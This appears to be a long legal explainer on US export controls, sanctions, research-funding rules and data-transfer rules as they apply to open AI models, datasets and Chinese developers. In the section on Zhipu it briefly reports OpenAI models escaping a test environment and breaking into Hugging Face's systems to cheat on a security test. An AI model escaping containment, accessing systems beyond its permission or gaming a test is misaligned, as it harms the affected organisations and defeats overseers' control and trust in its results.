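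Chinese scientists protested, and the China Computer Federation, a professional society, suspended cooperation with one of IEEE's member societies. IEEE lifted the restriction in early June after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. The publication exclusion already covered manuscripts sent to reviewers, so a reviewer at Huawei could read most submissions without anyone exporting controlled technology to the company.

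The 2026 NeurIPS dispute was over a sanctions rule in a handbook that the conference's foundation published on March 23. The foundation said it couldn't provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned institutions. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), this was the first time the conference had explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions.

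The handbook linked to OFAC's general search tool, which includes companies that are not SDNs. Researchers took the link to mean that Huawei, SenseTime and other Chinese technology companies were banned. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's report also wrongly described Huawei as an SDN. The restrictions on investing in a company like Huawei don't stop an American from reviewing its engineers' papers.

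Chinese researchers had a lot at stake and considerable influence. The Wire China cites an analysis showing that China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025 and that Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor. On March 25 the China Computer Federation urged researchers not to submit papers or provide academic services to the conference. The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential national body, withdrew funding for scientists to attend. Some researchers elsewhere joined the boycott. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no connection to a listed institution, announced she would not review papers that year.

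NeurIPS apologised on March 27, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and replaced the link with one to the SDN List, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor in London, still wanted to know whether the organisers had asked OFAC for an exemption. Other researchers suggested that the foundation leave US jurisdiction. Like RISC-V's move, leaving would help the foundation more than its American reviewers.

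#### The present policy

Under its *Institutional Eligibility* policy, NeurIPS now accepts submissions from institutions that OFAC labels "Non-SDN". It refuses papers from SDNs and from anyone it reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with one. The policy wrongly describes OFAC as part of the State Department.

NeurIPS presents peer review and publication for SDNs as strictly prohibited, but the law is less certain. OFAC accepted in 2004 that IEEE's ordinary peer review was exempt, and the same exemption seems to apply to SDNs. A finished paper is also a much clearer example of informational material than model weights are. NeurIPS's use of the word "affiliated" could even exclude an employee of a sanctioned bank who writes a paper in her own time. NeurIPS has some reason to be careful because liability under OFAC's rules is strict, but it could ask OFAC for guidance or a licence.

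The exemption for a finished paper doesn't clearly cover the services involved in attending a conference, such as registration, meals and a place to present. This has become more important for people in Iran since OFAC's conference licence was suspended.

#### What lasted after the apology

The apology didn't end the boycott. The Wire China reports that CAST still refused to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work. National bodies had also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making them more competitive. A former area chair, who helped oversee paper reviews at NeurIPS, said many of his peers had decided not to submit because it might seem "politically incorrect" and harm their careers.

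Those interviews took place before the submission deadline in May, so they show what some researchers intended to do but not how many stayed away. Cooperation was already declining before the handbook, which may have added to the decline. Marina Zhang, who analysed 1.4 million publications, found that joint AI research between China and the United States had peaked in 2019.

The main NeurIPS meeting was due to open in Sydney on December 6, 2026, with additional sites in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). Holding it in Australia doesn't remove the sanctions problem, because the foundation is based in San Diego.

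### Fundamental research and the new funding rules

Export controls do not cover most academic research, even before publication. Section 734.8 of the EAR excludes technology and software that arise during, or result from, fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Research does not qualify if the researchers have accepted restrictions on the results for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may review a paper before publication to protect a patent or remove its own confidential information, but the exclusion does not apply if the sponsor has a general right to stop publication.

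The exclusion for fundamental research can cover open AI projects before they release a model. Suppose a university group is training a language model and plans to publish the weights. If the work qualifies as fundamental research, the weights aren't subject to the EAR, so the group may share unfinished weights with a partner at a Chinese university on the Entity List. A company laboratory's work can qualify too, but if the laboratory decides to keep the weights secret, they become subject to the EAR from then on.

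The exclusion covers what the research produces, but not everything that goes into it. If a chip company gives the group confidential technology to speed up training, passing that technology to the Chinese partner may still need a licence. Section 734.8 also has no effect on OFAC's sanctions, so it wouldn't authorise working with a partner at an SDN.

#### NSF 26-022

Some American funding bodies now restrict research that export law permits. On July 8, 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, announced its *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* in notice NSF 26-022. Researchers may not use NSF money to collaborate with organisations on various US government lists, or with their employees. The senior researchers on a grant also may not hold a position at a listed organisation or accept research support from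 one. When applying for a grant, they and their university must certify that they comply.

The NSF policy covers 12 restricted party lists, including the Entity List, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. An American professor may write a paper with a colleague at a listed Chinese university without exporting anything subject to the EAR, but the same paper could break the terms of an NSF grant. At least for grant recipients, the Entity List thus works somewhat like a ban on dealings.

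NSF previously tried to reduce the risks of such projects case by case, but now considers this insufficient for organisations that the government has restricted on national security or foreign policy grounds. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the change "commendable and commonsense" (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). The argument for the change is that taxpayers need not fund every project that is legal.

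The case against banning collaboration with all employees of a listed institution is that the lists are a crude guide to which projects are dangerous. Mervis (2026) reports in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* that the lists name hundreds of leading Chinese institutions but omit a few, including Tsinghua. An American could therefore work on a sensitive AI project with Tsinghua, subject to other rules, but not on a harmless one with a listed university. The ban would also apply equally to an institution's mathematicians and its weapons engineers.

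The biggest uncertainty for open projects is what "collaboration" means. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* notes that NSF's announcement doesn't define the word, which could cover joint papers and data sharing. Merging an unsolicited patch seems unlikely to count, but months of joint work on a training method probably would. Universities have a strong reason to interpret the word broadly because a knowingly or recklessly false certification could expose them to damages under the False Claims Act.

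NSF planned to start enforcing the ban in the fiscal year that began on October 1, 2026, when its new grant guidance took effect. Since July 1, UC Irvine's *Prohibition on Institutional Agreements with Entities on the Section 1286 List* (2026) has barred the university from making or continuing agreements with organisations on the Entity List, with rare exceptions. A Senate bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would extend a ban on collaborating with listed organisations to all federally funded research.

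### Three contributors to an open model

Suppose an American non-profit maintains a translation model with public code and weights. The maintainers are US persons, and anyone may propose changes. One contributor lives in Isfahan, Iran, and is self-employed. Another is an engineer in Shenzhen whose employer is on the Entity List but not the SDN List. A third works in Moscow for an AI laboratory owned by a bank on the SDN List, and contributes as part of his job.

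| What the maintainers want to do | Resident of Iran | Employee of an Entity List company | Employee of an SDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the contributor download the public files | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Merge an unsolicited bug fix | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed, unless it supports the employer's products |
| Suggest changes or help with debugging | Risky without an OFAC licence | Allowed, if they share nothing unpublished that needs a BIS licence | Risky without an OFAC licence |
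| Sign a contributor agreement | Risky without an OFAC licence | Allowed | Not without an OFAC licence |
| Make the contributor a maintainer | Not safely without an OFAC licence | Allowed, with care over unpublished material | Not without an OFAC licence |
| Pay for new work | Not without an OFAC licence | Allowed | Not without an OFAC licence |
| Share unreleased weights | Not without permission under both regimes | May need a BIS licence, unless the fundamental research exclusion applies | Not without an OFAC licence |

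If the programmer in Isfahan sends a finished correction, the maintainers can rely on the informational materials exemption and merge it. If the correction fails a test, the Linux Foundation advises the maintainers to fix it themselves. Telling her about the failure carries the same legal uncertainty as reporting a crash to a sanctioned author.

A contributor agreement is risky for a contributor in an embargoed country because it often covers future contributions, which the exemption doesn't protect. If she moved permanently to Berlin, the embargo would generally no longer prevent the maintainers from working with her as they would with anyone else.

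The maintainers can discuss the patch with the engineer in Shenzhen, ideally in the project's public forum. They may also accept her as a maintainer and pay her. They have to be careful with a private security fix or an early copy of the next model, because giving it to her for her employer's use could be an unlicensed export. If an NSF grant pays for the maintainers' work, the grant also requires them to ask their university whether the discussion counts as collaboration, which a volunteer on the same project wouldn't have to do.

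The engineer in Moscow is the hardest case. The maintainers may merge a general bug fix that he sends without being asked, but they shouldn't help him revise it. They should refuse code that adds support for the bank's own AI product, even if a friend in another country submits it for him.

A developer employed by a sanctioned bank might say he wrote his patch at home on a Sunday. The bank's listing doesn't make him personally blocked, so genuine private work would be treated differently from work for the bank. But the maintainers would have to judge whether the bank had asked for the patch or would benefit from their help, and a personal e-mail address wouldn't settle either question. They could ask him for evidence, as the kernel project did, or merge the fix and leave his questions unanswered. If he left the bank for an unsanctioned employer, they could discuss his next patch with him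 normally.

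## Do these rules cover shared datasets?

Export controls rarely restrict a dataset that anyone can download, because the publication exclusion covers information as well as software. The main limit on sharing data is a 2025 Justice Department rule that bars Americans from selling large sets of personal data to China and five other countries. The rule mostly does not restrict free publication. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, has set tighter limits on the data it controls.

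### Data under the export rules

Many datasets, such as a collection of restaurant reviews, would need no export licence even if they were secret, because they aren't "technology" under the EAR. Data about dangerous pathogens can count as technology. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of proprietary information on producing Nipah virus or the toxin ricin.

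If a laboratory shares such data only with chosen partners, the data is unpublished and sharing it may require a licence. AI companies face this problem when they test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody wants to publish the resulting dataset of questions and answers, and many of the best testers are foreign. Showing the results to a Canadian colleague in San Francisco can be a deemed export to Canada.

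Bloomfield and colleagues note that some biological technology can go without a licence to members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. Testers from elsewhere may need a licence, which can take a month or more, while companies try to finish testing in weeks. Training a model only on public data doesn't remove the difficulty, since the model may combine public facts into new information that is controlled.

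#### Military data

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control "technical data" about weapons. They exempt data in the "public domain", but posting a file on a website may not qualify it. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* advises that people can make such data public only by means listed in the ITAR or with the State Department's authorisation. BIS, by contrast, mainly asks whether the public can get the file.

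In 2015 the State Department proposed to deny public-domain status to anything released without its approval or that of one of three other agencies. Export Law Blog's *That Was Then; This is Now* (2015) called this a Catch-22, because the exemption for public information would apply only if the government had approved the release.

People who build training sets from the web should therefore be careful with military material. Gibson Dunn (2008) warned exporters not to assume that a photograph of military equipment was outside the ITAR just because someone had posted it online. Many such photographs reveal nothing technical. But a project that scrapes a leaked maintenance manual for a fighter jet can't safely republish it merely because it was already online.

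### The bulk data rule

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) took effect on April 8, 2025. Like most sanctions, the rule (28 CFR Part 202) is based on IEEPA, but it restricts only certain deals involving data. Its countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

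The rule limits access by those governments and by "covered persons". These include companies based in the six countries, foreign companies at least half owned by covered persons or the governments, and foreigners who mainly live there or work for a covered company or government. Citizenship alone doesn't make someone a covered person, so a Chinese citizen who lives in Paris and works for a French company is not one. A Chinese student in Boston counts as a US person while she is there, unless the department has designated her individually. Showing her controlled technology could still be a deemed export.

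The Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of questions and answers about the rule, lists how much data counts as "bulk".

| Data about Americans | Threshold |
|---|---:|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Three related kinds of biological data, such as large-scale protein measurements | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
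| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Other personal identifiers, in certain combinations | 100,000 people |

If a dataset combines several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. There is no minimum for location data from listed government sites, or for sensitive data marketed as being about government personnel.

The rule still covers data with people's names removed, because the Department of Justice thinks foreign governments can use large anonymised datasets to identify individuals. The definition of biometric identifiers covers facial images and voice prints only if they are enrolled in a system for recognising people, so a face-recognition database would count, but a set of ordinary street photographs probably would not.

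#### Which deals the rule covers

The rule applies when a covered person gets access to bulk data through data brokerage, a vendor agreement, a job or an investment. Data brokerage means selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial deal, and the rule prohibits it with covered persons. It usually allows the other three if the American side follows government security requirements that keep the covered person from seeing identifiable data. For bulk genomic data, the rule prohibits all four.

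An American who sells bulk data to a foreigner outside the six countries of concern must have the buyer promise by contract not to pass it on to one of those countries or to a covered person. An ordinary open licence can't contain that promise, because it lets the buyer give the data to anyone.

The department's default is to refuse licence applications. The maximum civil penalty is $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Unlike OFAC, the department doesn't apply strict liability, so a person is liable only if they knew, or reasonably should have known, what was happening.

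#### Publishing data for free

The rule does not cover free publication, for two reasons. It covers only commercial transactions, meaning those that involve payment or something else of value. Its definition of "sensitive personal data" also excludes data already lawfully available through sources such as "unrestricted and open-access repositories", according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal rules. A laboratory uploading its data for the first time can rely only on the absence of payment, because the data is not yet public, while someone who later copies the public file can rely on both reasons.

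The second protection has limits. Stolen medical records are not "lawfully" available, even if thousands of people have downloaded them. A repository that approves each user may not count as "unrestricted". The rule's narrow exemption for informational materials adds little, because it excludes technical data such as a table of genomes.

The rule can still cover training data if an AI model can reproduce it. In the first example in CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions*, an American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern has a chatbot that can reproduce the bulk personal data it was trained on. An open-weight model that had memorised patients' records could raise a similar problem if its developer sold access to a Chinese company, but releasing the weights for free would again lack the commercial element.

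#### A worked example

Suppose a privately funded American hospital has the genomes and health records of 5,000 Americans who all agreed to open sharing. It removes their names and posts the data publicly online. A laboratory in Shanghai downloads everything without paying or promising anything in return. The bulk data rule doesn't prohibit this, even though the dataset contains 50 times the threshold number of genomes.

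If the hospital instead keeps the data private and licenses it to the laboratory for $50,000, that is prohibited data brokerage. The maximum civil penalty would be $368,136, because the limit is the greater of that amount and twice the price, which is $100,000. Hiring the laboratory to analyse the genomes would also be prohibited, even though the hospital would be paying the laboratory.

The health records alone would be below the threshold of 10,000 people. But data transactions between the same parties count together over 12 months, so if the hospital sold records on 5,000 patients to the laboratory in March and on another 6,000 in October, the total would be 11,000 and the rule would apply. The hospital could still hire the laboratory to analyse all 11,000 records if it followed the security requirements, because the stricter rules for genomes don't cover health data.

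The hospital and the laboratory could also write a paper together without paying each other. The Department of Justice explains that an interest in joint research or the prospect of co-authorship is not normally enough to make data sharing commercial. UCSF's *RPAC Memo 25-04 Guidance on DOJ Bulk Data Rule* (2026) treats individual researchers who exchange datasets for other data or tools as generally exempt. The University of Illinois Chicago's *U.S. Department of Justice Data Security Program* says that researchers and students living in the six countries would not be able to access data, which is stricter than the department's explanation. UCSF's reading is closer, though a researcher who received valuable software in return for data might have trouble showing that the exchange wasn't commercial.

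Federal funding would change the result. In an example from the rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, an American hospital with a federal grant for genomic research hires a covered foreign laboratory for the project and gives it bulk genomic data. The transfer is exempt, but it would be prohibited without the grant. The grant has to direct or authorise the deal, so a hospital can't use an unrelated grant to excuse a sale. The exemption lets funding agencies set their own conditions, and NIH has set strict ones.

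### NIH's limits

NIH keeps much of its sensitive human data in controlled-access repositories, which researchers must apply to use. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) barred institutions in the same six countries from using these repositories, effective April 4, 2025. The ban applies to any amount of data, whether or not anyone pays for it. Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases* reports that the ban covered data on cancer, Alzheimer's disease and adolescent brain development, and that NIH also ended ongoing projects there.

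A week earlier, NIH had restricted AI models trained on its controlled genomic data, wherever the researchers were. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model's parameters as derived from the data. Approved researchers may share the parameters only with collaborators NIH has also approved, and must delete them when the project ends. They therefore can't release the weights openly. NIH called this a temporary pause and asked for advice, because models may memorise and leak their training data.

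In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed to require controlled access for data from more of the research it funds. The draft lists 11 types of human data, including genomes, health data and images of the head or face. Researchers could share these data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the researchers' institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement required or authorised open sharing. A website that only asked users to register would not count as controlled access. Data already shared before the policy took effect could stay open.

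This proposal would affect open datasets more than the bulk data rule does, because NIH-funded researchers would need a reason to publish covered data freely. It was still under consideration in November 2026, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of changes in research policy.

### Proposals for biological training data

Some scientists want to restrict data because of what an AI model could learn from it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of five Biosecurity Data Levels. Most biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 would include genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 4 would cover data on variants of potentially pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains.

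Researchers would need managed access at level 1. At the highest levels, they would have to run their code inside a secure computing system and take out only checked results. The weights of models trained on the most hazardous data should also stay inside that system, so those models could not be released openly.

The case for these controls starts with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Its developers left viruses that infect complex organisms out of the training data, and the model performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the researchers behind the proposal then trained it further on such viruses, and it got better at predicting their sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The experiment suggests that people can undo a developer's precautions if they have both the open weights and the missing data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues argue that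 controlling the data could therefore make it safer to release models openly.

The proposal covers only newly created data, so it wouldn't withdraw the virus sequences already online. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues also assume that measurements of how viruses behave are especially useful for training dangerous models. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if such predictions worked more generally.

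Delay is another concern. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked early in that outbreak. The proposal would lift restrictions on a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but scientists may need the data before officials agree that the outbreak is significant.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and researchers would get guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. These safeguards partly resemble those *Freedman* required for film censorship. The controls would also apply to privately funded scientists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still described the levels as a proposal.

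If Congress adopted them, restricted datasets could also fall outside the EAR's publication and fundamental research exclusions. A foreign scientist might then need both the data repository's approval and a BIS licence.

### Dataset hosts and volunteer labellers

A host that offers free public downloads faces fairly little risk under the bulk data rule. The risk grows if it sells access to private datasets, because it may then be brokering data itself. A host can't inspect every upload for Americans' location histories, but the rule's knowledge standard partly protects it if it had no reason to suspect a problem. Harvard Dataverse, a repository for research data, passes the Justice Department's guidance on to users in *DOJ Data Security Program*.

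People who label or clean data present a different problem because they create something new. Suppose an American project wants a volunteer in Tehran to mark signs of disease on chest X-rays from 12,000 Americans. If the X-rays are already lawfully public, the bulk data rule doesn't apply. If they are private, the rule still doesn't seem to cover unpaid work, but giving the volunteer free computing time in return could make the arrangement commercial.

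Sanctions are a greater obstacle than export controls when a project wants someone in an embargoed country to label X-rays for a shared dataset. Training that person and correcting their labels could count as providing them a service, and the exemption for informational materials probably doesn't cover labels that don't exist yet. It would be safer for the labeler to download public X-rays, label them on their own initiative and publish the result, which the project could then copy as finished material.

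Sanctions rules allow the project to train and pay a labeller in Shenzhen, unless she or an employer she is acting for is blocked. For public X-rays, that is generally enough. If the project pays her to label private ones, it must follow the security requirements, which means masking the images well enough that she can't link them to patients. If she can't label masked images, the project needs a Justice Department licence, which it probably wouldn't get.

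## What would sanctions on a Chinese developer mean for people who use its models?

The effect on users would depend on which restriction the US government chose. If the government put a developer on the Entity List, Americans could keep downloading and running its published models. If the developer were put on the SDN List, Americans could no longer pay it or safely help it, and it would be unclear whether they could legally use files it had already released. As of December 2026, one leading Chinese developer of open models, Zhipu, was on the Entity List. US officials had threatened another, Moonshot AI, with sanctions but had not imposed any.

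Sanctions on a Chinese developer could affect many American companies. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the three most-used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, DoorDash uses Moonshot's Kimi for some internal tasks, and the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi.

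### What the government has done and threatened

#### Zhipu

BIS added Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025. Zhipu kept releasing open models, and Americans kept using them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a security test. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards interfered because the requests contained real attack code. Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. The Entity List did not prevent this, because Hugging Face used published weights and did not need to send Zhipu anything.

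Zhipu's later models were even more powerful. In September, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open model could write complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites the finding in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

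#### DeepSeek

In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the Commerce Department had not published the listing by June 18, 2026, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*. More than 100 other companies were awaiting listing. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and of trying to get restricted American chips through shell companies.

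People familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay. A listing takes effect only when it is published, so the committee's approval did not restrict what Americans could send to DeepSeek.

#### Moonshot

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It came close to the best American models on several benchmarks and cost much less to use. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine leading Chinese open models and could sanction developers that had stolen from American companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

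Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that on July 22 the White House accused Moonshot of creating K3 by improperly using Nvidia chips and distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training K3 on Fable's outputs. Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also doubted the charge because of the timing. Because of the June shutdown, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks before Moonshot announced K3.

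This is a good objection to the claim about Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out distillation from older American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had also made that broader accusation. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which competes with Moonshot, did not think distillation could explain K3's performance. Even if he is right, Moonshot could have built most of K3's abilities itself and still have taken something from American models.

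China's Commerce Ministry replied that the United States had no evidence and had ignored the "extremely short interval" between the American and Chinese releases. It promised "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed Chinese interests. It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the ministry denied the practice while arguing that it was widespread in both countries.

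Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27. In a letter, 179 AI companies asked the administration to preserve American access to open models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted the government to prevent distillation by companies in authoritarian countries that were trying to overtake the United States.

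#### The position today

As of mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). In November, Reuters reported that officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies but were discussing a milder plan to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

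OFAC has, however, used a law on intellectual property theft against Chinese investors. On October 19 it sanctioned several venture funds linked to the Beijing firm Qiji Chuangtan, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). The law might be harder to use against Moonshot, because it targets significant theft of trade secrets, and it is unclear whether the answers a company sells to its customers can be trade secrets.

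The October sanctions are also an exception to the advice that a company not on the SDN List is "not a problem". OFAC put the funds on its Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, but still blocked their property and banned almost all transactions with them. If OFAC did the same to a model developer, users who checked only the SDN List would miss the sanctions.

### One startup under four restrictions

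Suppose an American startup downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3, fine-tunes it to review legal contracts and publishes the new version. The startup also reports bugs to Moonshot and pays for Moonshot's hosted service to help its own programmers write code. The table shows what would change under four restrictions. The last column assumes that the Pentagon extends its existing ban on DeepSeek's models to Moonshot's.

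| What the startup does | Entity List | SDN List | Import ban | Defence procurement ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads K3 | Allowed | Probably allowed, but untested | Depends on the rule | Allowed |
| Fine-tunes its copy | Allowed | Probably allowed, but untested | Depends on the rule | Allowed, but not for use on defence contracts |
| Republishes the result | Allowed | Less certain | Could be banned | Allowed |
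| Reports bugs to Moonshot | Allowed, if it sends nothing that needs a BIS licence | Risky without an OFAC licence | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Pays for the hosted service | Allowed, but sending private code may need a BIS licence | Not without an OFAC licence | Probably banned | Allowed, but not for use on defence contracts |

#### Entity List designation

An Entity List designation would restrict what Americans send to Moonshot, but officials were mainly worried about what Americans were getting from it. For this reason, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the proposal a "puzzling" use of export controls on imports. The startup could still download K3, fine-tune it and pay Moonshot. It could also publish its own version for everyone, including Moonshot, because the EAR doesn't cover published weights.

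A bug report that only says K3 crashes on long contracts is unlikely to need a licence. But if Moonshot's entry covered all items subject to the EAR, the startup would need a licence to attach its own unreleased source code or fine-tuned weights, even if they were classed as EAR99. It could avoid this by publishing the relevant code first.

Using the hosted service could also involve an unlicensed export, though less visibly. A programmer who asks it to repair a private program sends the source code to Moonshot's servers. If she ran K3 on the startup's own machines, nothing would reach Moonshot.

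Users of Zhipu's models already have to consider this question. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* warns that Chinese systems may be processing large amounts of private American code, because the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu's models. Whether that involves exports to Zhipu depends on who runs the models. An American provider that runs the published weights on its own servers doesn't have to send Zhipu any customer code.

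#### SDN designation

If OFAC put Moonshot on the SDN List, the startup would have to stop paying for the hosted service. OFAC might allow a short period to end existing contracts, as it did for some transactions with the venture funds. Switching to a free account wouldn't help, because Americans generally may not receive services from an SDN. The startup also couldn't buy the same service from a foreign subsidiary if Moonshot owned at least half of it.

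Bug reports would become risky, as they are with any sanctioned author, but the startup could still fix its own copy.

The law is least settled on the weights. The startup could argue that a released copy isn't Moonshot's property, as the Fifth Circuit decided about Tornado Cash's unchangeable code, or that K3 is exempt as informational material. Its argument would be strongest if it had downloaded the files before the designation and received nothing more from Moonshot. It could make a similar argument about a later model, which would already be finished before the startup downloaded it. But software that automatically fetched every update from Moonshot's account would look more like a continuing relationship.

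Fine-tuning raises another problem because OFAC's version of the exemption doesn't cover substantive alterations. That limit makes most sense when an American improves a work for a sanctioned person, but the startup is improving its own copy for its own customers. OFAC could still argue that Moonshot had an interest in what the startup was altering, particularly if Moonshot's licence still applied to the new version.

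Republishing would be somewhat riskier than private use because the startup would be passing Moonshot's work on to others, perhaps under Moonshot's licence. The startup could respond that the exemption protects the circulation of existing information.

The exception for goods in sanctions under the 2022 intellectual property law might not cover a developer's weights. OFAC's entries for the venture funds ban all transactions "except for the importation of goods", and a downloaded file may not be a "good".

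#### An import ban

The Commerce Department can restrict foreign communications technology through its Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests using it to stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese developers' services. The startup would then probably lose Moonshot's hosted service. Whether it could keep its own copy of K3 would depend on how Commerce wrote the rule.

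Commerce has used the programme against a single company before. In June 2024 it banned the Russian firm Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. Antivirus software has deep access to its users' computers, and Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services. Customers could keep using copies they already had without penalty, but Kaspersky could no longer update them.

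The argument against Kaspersky applies well to Moonshot's hosted service, which receives customers' data. It is weaker for downloaded weights, because Moonshot can't see what the startup does with its own copy. So the government would have to show that the model itself was dangerous, and it could cite tests in which Chinese models were unusually vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

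Commerce could instead ban a whole category of products, as it did with Chinese technology in internet-connected vehicles in January 2025. The vehicle rule covers software that companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction design, develop or supply. It excludes open-source software, unless someone has modified it for proprietary purposes and not shared the result. If Commerce copied that exclusion for AI, the startup might be allowed to publish its version of K3 but not to keep it private. If it left the exclusion out, it would have to decide whether K3 was still a Chinese product after an American company fine-tuned it.

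Both kinds of ban could face a challenge under the informational materials exemption, because the ICTS programme relies on IEEPA. Under the purpose test that Judge Nichols applied to the TikTok restrictions, a ban justified by security flaws would be more likely to survive than one justified by Chinese propaganda. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes testing models for "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" as well as for security flaws. Moonshot's users would have a much stronger case if Commerce banned K3 because of its political answers.

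*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* prefers to keep out stolen technology through the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents, copyrights or trade secrets. An American company would have to file a complaint and prove its claim. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's power over imported "articles" does not extend to digital data sent electronically. The commission might therefore be able to stop a disk containing K3 at the border but not a download.

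#### A federal procurement ban

A federal procurement ban on some Chinese models is already in force. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced by AGORA, required the Pentagon to remove from its systems any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High Flyer. The ban also covers AI from any developer that High Flyer funds or owns at least 20 percent of. Defence contractors may not use these models to perform their contracts. The Secretary of Defense can grant exceptions for purposes such as scientific research and security testing.

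The section doesn't name Moonshot, but it required the Secretary to consider excluding AI made by other developers that posed a national security risk, including any developer based in China. If he issued guidance covering K3, contractors would have to stop using it for defence work as well.

The ban applies to work on a particular contract, so a contractor that used DeepSeek's model only for its public website would not break the rule. The section does not cover civilian agencies. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using one of Alibaba's models to help people search proposed regulations.

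Section 1532 is unclear about fine-tuned models. It covers AI that DeepSeek developed, including "successor artificial intelligence." If an American company fine-tuned a DeepSeek model, most of the work would still be DeepSeek's, but the company could argue that it had developed the new version. A contractor would be wise to treat the model as banned until the Pentagon or a court decided otherwise.

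Contractors may also find it hard to tell which model they are using. Someone who subscribed to Cursor's Composer 2 might not know it was based on Kimi. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that people can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

### What an American host would face

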